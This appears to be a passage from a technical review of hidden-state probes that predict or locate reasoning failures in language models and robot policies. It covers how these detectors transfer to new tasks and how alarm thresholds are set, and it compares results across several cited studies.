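*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested a much stronger text reader, DeBERTa-v3-large, which is a language model fine-tuned to read the first 48 tokens of another model's reasoning. Those tokens were used to predict whether that model would solve a logic question, and only attempts that had not yet stated an answer were included. On the first set of 599 questions, DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.770 and the activation probe had 0.758. The reasoning model's confidence in its tokens had 0.515, so comparing the probe only with confidence would suggest a large advantage for activations.

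The study originally labelled each attempt by the model's last answer, although the model often kept writing after its first. When the study relabelled the attempts by their first answer, the tie disappeared. DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777. On a second set, labelled by the first answer from the start, DeBERTa again did about as well as the probe.

Much of what both detectors learned may have been question difficulty. The second set contained 1,164 harder questions, and its baseline combined token confidence with six facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof. This baseline scored 0.681, activations scored 0.683, and the two together scored 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline had a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. It also depended slightly on how the computer broke ties when assigning questions to folds. The interval excluded zero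 in 16 of 31 random ways of breaking ties, so whether the gain was statistically significant depended on how ties were broken.

In the earlier test on paired answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs. The baseline did so in only 52%, because the question facts are identical within a pair and only token confidence can differ. Question difficulty is also identical within a pair, so it cannot explain the probe's result. The activations therefore contained information about the particular attempt as well as the question.

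The visible text contained much of the same information. A simple classifier based on word frequencies picked the correct answer in 75% of the pairs, and DeBERTa did so in 72%. With only 73 pairs, small differences between these figures mean little. The effect is also uncertain in other settings, because the probe succeeded in 53% of pairs on school maths problems and 57% on another version of the same model, and the interval around each figure included chance.

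### Finding the step where reasoning failed

Activations might be more useful for locating an error than for predicting that one exists. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* defines the failing step by experiment. The researchers had the model continue from points throughout each failed solution, usually eight or sixteen times per point. The failing step was the first from which the success rate stayed at or below 10%.

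They trained one probe directly to find this step from a completed solution. On 2,289 held-out failures by the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's prediction was within two steps of the correct one 46.3% of the time. Always choosing the same fraction of the way through the solution was as close 46.9% of the time, and the probe did not beat this rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings, so the activations may hold some information about the step's location beyond what the solution's length provides.

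The good overall AUROC also hid uneven error rates. At a threshold of 0.5, the correctness probe missed 81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's failures in which one step had made success very unlikely, compared with 47% of those in which another attempt could still succeed from every point tested. A team that cares about one kind of failure should report its detection rate separately.

Two flaws limit the conclusion about location. Labels based on eight or sixteen attempts are noisy, so even a perfect detector might not match them. An alignment error also shifted the recorded token positions by up to 512 tokens, so for about half of the solutions, the activation recorded for the final step came from an earlier one. Before trusting any result, good or bad, an engineer should print the tokens at the recorded positions for a few dozen runs and check that they are the intended ones.

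## Carrying a detector over to new tasks

A team that has built a detector for one task will usually want to use it on the next without recording new failures. The old detector may still work, it may rank runs well but raise far too many false alarms, or it may do no better than guessing. A refitted detector often works where the old one fails, so a low score from the old detector doesn't mean that the activations carry no signal on the new task.

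### How a transfer goes wrong

The earlier two-coordinate example can show three problems. Suppose all runs on the old task share one topic, so the topic term u is zero. Then x₁ = y and x₂ = e, and a detector that flags a run when x₁ is above zero makes no mistakes. The table shows how this detector performs on three new tasks.

| What changes on the new task | Old detector's AUROC | AUROC after refitting | False alarms at the old threshold | Cosine between class shifts |
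|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new topic adds 10 to both coordinates in every run | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Topics vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 | 0.56 | 0.998 | 46% | 1 |
| Failures change x₂ instead of x₁ | 0.50 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

When the new topic adds 10 everywhere, failures still score higher than successes, so the team only needs a new threshold. When topics vary, the class shift stays in the same place, but structural noise now hides it. When failures change x₂, the signal is just as strong but points in a different direction.

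AUROC alone can't distinguish new noise from a signal that has moved. Let w be the old scoring direction, scaled to length 1, δ the class shift on the new task, and s the standard deviation of the scores within each class. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width,

AUROC = Φ( w·δ / (√2 s) ).

If w·δ has fallen towards zero, the signal has moved. If s has grown, there is new noise along the old direction. A team can estimate s from successes alone, but it needs labelled failures to estimate δ. If refitting also gives a low AUROC, the layer may hold no linear signal for the new task, or the team may have too few labels to find it.

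### What a cosine can show

The cosines in the table compare class shifts, not probe weights. When topics vary, the refitted probe scores along x₁ − x₂. This direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with the old one, even though the class shift is unchanged.

Sampling noise also lowers the cosine between estimated directions. In the earlier model with 4,096 dimensions and 200 examples, the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.31 with the true one, so two independent estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of about 0.31² = 0.10. To allow for this, a team can split one task's data in half, estimate the class shift on each half and compute the cosine between the two estimates. If it is no higher than the cosine between estimates from different tasks, each made with the same number of examples, then a low cosine between tasks is not evidence that the signal moved.

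### Correctness probes on other question sets

Cho and colleagues trained probes with five PLS components on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other sets of supplied answers: SciQ (science exam questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia). Across eight models, the average AUROC on the three sets was between 0.39 and 0.66. They also trained on three datasets at a time and tested on a fourth. The last column below averages their separate results for probes refitted on each dataset with eight components.

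| Average AUROC on the three sets | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained jointly on other datasets | Refitted on each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |

The refitted probes show the signal was present on every set, so the TruthfulQA probes mostly used the wrong direction. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper's separate scores for Qwen2-1.5B on the three sets average 0.65, not 0.53.

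On HaluEval, TruthfulQA probes had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47, below chance for all six models listed, while refitted probes reached about 0.99. Cho and colleagues report a cosine of 0.08, in absolute value, between the two directions and conclude that the signal lies in a different direction on HaluEval. The cosine is weak evidence for this, because two noisy estimates of the same direction could have a cosine that small. It also doesn't explain the low scores. With equal noise in all directions, even a cosine of −0.08 would give an AUROC of about 0.43, not 0.18.

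Sampling noise would pull the scores towards 0.5, so scores this far below it suggest that some feature the probe uses has the opposite relation to truth in HaluEval. This feature could be the machine-written style of that benchmark's false answers. Perhaps detailed answers are more often true in one dataset and more often false in the other. If so, the two directions may differ because only one of them tracks errors.

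### Why joint training helps

Joint training raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 on the five instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests. A simple example shows why this can work. Each task's class shift is the sum of a part of length 2 that all tasks share and a part of length 4 specific to that task. The specific parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

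A detector that scores along one task's exact class shift has an AUROC of 0.999 on that task but 0.74 on a new one. Averaging the class shifts of three tasks keeps the part they share and shrinks the parts specific to each task, which raises the AUROC on a new task to 0.82. With very many tasks, the AUROC would approach 0.92 but never reach 0.999, because the new task's specific part is missing from the training data. This fits the table, where refitting did better than joint training for every model.

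Joint training barely helped the three GPT-2 models, whose AUROCs rose by 0.003 to 0.052. These were the only models below 1 billion parameters and the only ones without instruction tuning, so Cho and colleagues can't say which difference matters. Training on three datasets also probably gave the probes more labelled answers than training on TruthfulQA alone. A comparison with equal numbers of labels would separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

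### Question-only probes

Probes that use only the question transferred better. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested them on five narrower sets. For comparison, they trained a text-based predictor on a separate model's embeddings of the same questions. The ranges below cover six language models.

| Questions | AUROC from activations | AUROC from question text |
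|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, held out | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the question text was usually the better predictor. On the next four sets, activations were almost always better, often by a wide margin. A test on familiar questions can therefore miss the advantage of activations on new ones. But on arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.913, compared with 0.835 for its activations.

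Several differences might explain why these probes transferred better than those trained on TruthfulQA. TriviaQA covers many subjects, so it may act like several datasets. The training sets were also far larger, and the labels came from the models' own answers. A question-only probe may also learn how familiar a subject is to the model, which matters for both cities and birth years. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on the narrower sets, the directions were mostly close to perpendicular to each other and transferred less reliably.

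Their results include a clear threshold problem. On the cities questions, the TriviaQA direction had an AUROC of 0.842 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but its accuracy at the TriviaQA threshold was only 51.5%. Refitting on cities raised the accuracy to 76.2%. These accuracies appear to give correct and incorrect answers equal weight. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.842 allows an accuracy of 76% at the best threshold, so a new threshold alone would probably have recovered nearly all of the loss.

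The opposite happened on GSM8K, where the TriviaQA direction was close to chance but probes refitted on GSM8K were 65% to 67% accurate, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.72. The activations therefore hold some information about maths errors, but no new threshold on the TriviaQA direction would have recovered it.

The best layer can also change from task to task. On simple arithmetic, the direction for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.835 at layer 76, which was the best layer for trivia, but 0.979 at layer 32. The researchers found layer 32 by searching on the arithmetic questions, so 0.979 is somewhat optimistic, but the gap is large enough to justify searching the layers again when refitting.

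### Whether robot failures share a region

Work on robots offers some evidence that failures on different tasks share a signal. *SAFE* (2025) uses t-SNE to plot activations from the robot policy π0-FAST. Failed runs from different household tasks ended up in the same region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". In one run, the activations stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

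The zone may reflect a symptom shared by many failures more than a general representation of failure. When π0-FAST failed in this simulation, its movements usually became unstable and the arm drifted into odd positions, often out of the camera's view. Such failures would look alike on any task. OpenVLA more often froze or shook in place, and its failures formed many small clusters. On a physical robot with more varied tasks, the plot did not clearly separate failures from successes.

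The researchers trained small neural networks on activations from some tasks and tested them on activations from other tasks. The table compares one of these networks with a Mahalanobis detector, which measures whether an activation is closer to past failures or past successes.

| AUROC | *SAFE*, seen tasks | *SAFE*, unseen tasks | Mahalanobis, seen | Mahalanobis, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.620 | 0.589 |
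| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.936 | 0.838 |
| π0, simulated | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.771 | 0.743 |
| π0 reproduction, second simulator | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.884 | 0.528 |
| π0-FAST, physical robot | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.755 | 0.539 |

The network transferred well in simulation, losing at most 0.10, but it lost 0.23 on the physical robot. The plots would suggest this pattern, but they don't predict every result. OpenVLA's failures did not fall in a single zone, yet its detector transferred without loss.

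A later study, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found larger losses. It counted an alarm as correct only if the alarm came no later than the failure. It averaged the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%, so a perfect detector scores 100 and guessing scores about 20 at best. The study's own detector, VLA-TuG, learns only from the part of each failed run before the failure.

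| Score on seen → unseen tasks | VLA-TuG | *SAFE*, recurrent version | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 67.9 → 40.2 | 64.6 → 40.4 | 69.6 → 30.6 |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 67.0 → 47.0 | 64.7 → 41.2 | 64.4 → 22.3 |
| New skills, such as pressing or stacking | 67.8 → 39.0 | 62.5 → 30.1 | 71.2 → 15.9 |
| New tasks on a physical robot | 47.6 → 25.8 | 44.5 → 25.1 | 43.0 → 19.6 |

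All three detectors lost much of their advantage over guessing on new tasks. When the test held out whole skills, the Mahalanobis detector was the best of the three on seen tasks and the worst on the new skills. VLA-TuG's lead on the physical robot is too small to matter, and it disappears if the recorded failure times move one second later.

The two studies use different measures, and they may also be detecting different things. A frozen or flailing arm probably looks similar on every task, while the moments before a mistake depend more on what the robot is trying to do. In an ablation that supports this, Podolinsky and colleagues instead trained their detector mainly on steps after the failure, and its score on new skills fell from 39.0 to 17.0. A shared failure region may therefore be more useful for noticing that a robot has failed than for stopping it before it fails.

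### False alarms on unseen tasks

Robotics teams often set thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses the scores of successful runs. With n successes and a target false-alarm rate of q, a simple version takes each success's highest score, sorts these from low to high, and uses the score at position (n + 1)(1 − q), rounded up, as the threshold. This keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below q if new successes resemble the old ones, which they may not on a new task. In *SAFE*, thresholds set on seen tasks caused more false alarms than intended on unseen tasks in three of five benchmarks.

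Podolinsky and colleagues compared conformal thresholds with a stricter method called Learn-then-Test, which accepts a threshold only if the calibration runs show, with 90% confidence, that false alarms stay below one target and early detections stay above another. Otherwise it gives no threshold.

| Method and false-alarm target | False alarms, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Early detections, unseen tasks |
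|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 20% | 19.2% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Conformal, 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 35.3% |

An ordinary conformal threshold with a 10% target lowered the false-alarm rate almost as much as Learn-then-Test did. Most of the benefit that Podolinsky and colleagues present as an advantage of Learn-then-Test therefore came from leaving a wider margin. Learn-then-Test also gave a threshold in only seven of the 14 runs at this target, and its averages cover only those seven. Getting no threshold is still useful, because a team learns that its calibration data can't support the rates it wants.

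### Whether fewer dimensions help

Only one of these studies directly compares detectors that use different numbers of dimensions on new tasks. Cho and colleagues trained two probes for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, one using all 3,584 dimensions and the other using five PLS components.

| AUROC | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,584 dimensions | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Five PLS components | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

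They suggest that PLS removes variation specific to the training dataset and keeps a signal that all the datasets share. But PLS uses labels only from TruthfulQA, so it can't distinguish the two. A simpler explanation is that PLS reduces sampling noise. In the model of shared and specific parts, a direction estimated from 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions has an AUROC of 0.61 on a new task. If it were estimated in 20 dimensions that contain the old task's whole class shift, the AUROC would be 0.73, even though the direction would still include the old task's specific part. A better-tuned penalty at full width might help as much as PLS, as it did on familiar tasks.

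The other studies don't settle the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a single direction at full width transferred well, but they did not test a reduced version. In both robot studies, a detector that combined PCA with clustering did poorly on most unseen tasks. That detector differed from the others in its scoring rule as well as its dimension, so the result is weak evidence about PCA.

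Reduction can also make a later refit worse. If the team keeps only those 20 dimensions, and they contain nothing specific to the new task, even a perfect refit within them reaches only 0.92, compared with 0.999 at full width. A team should therefore store the original activations and choose the dimensions again when it refits.

### Refitting, joint training or a new threshold

The choice depends on which labels the team can get on the new task. Even ten failures and 40 successes are enough to show that an old detector with an AUROC of 0.80 beats guessing, but the standard error of about 0.09 is too large to choose between two similar detectors.

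If the AUROC has not dropped on the new task and only the false-alarm rate is wrong, the easiest fix is to set a new threshold, which requires only successes. For a 5% target, the conformal rule needs at least 19 successes, and with exactly 19 it sets the threshold at their highest score. The false-alarm rate averages 5% across many such sets, but in one set in ten it will exceed 11%. With 99 successes, one set in ten will have a rate above about 8%.

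If the AUROC has fallen to chance, a new threshold can't help, because the detector will catch only 5% of failures at a 5% false alarm rate. Refitting the probe gave the best results wherever the studies compared it with the alternatives, but a full-width probe fitted to 20 new failures alone will be noisy. The team can add the new failures to the old data, or change the penalty from α‖w‖² to α‖w − w_old‖², which pulls the weights towards the old probe instead of towards zero. Changing the penalty makes sense only if the old probe still beats chance on the new task.

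Joint training is the best option when a detector must work on tasks that nobody has labeled yet, as with a general-purpose robot. The training tasks should be as varied as possible. To test the detector, the team should leave each task out of training in turn and score the detector on that task. The spread of those scores shows how badly the detector might do on a new task.

A probe needs refitting for a new model even if the task stays the same. When Cho and colleagues applied a GPT-2 probe to GPT-2-Medium, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe fitted to GPT-2-Medium itself. A GPT-2-Medium probe applied to GPT-2 scored 0.50.
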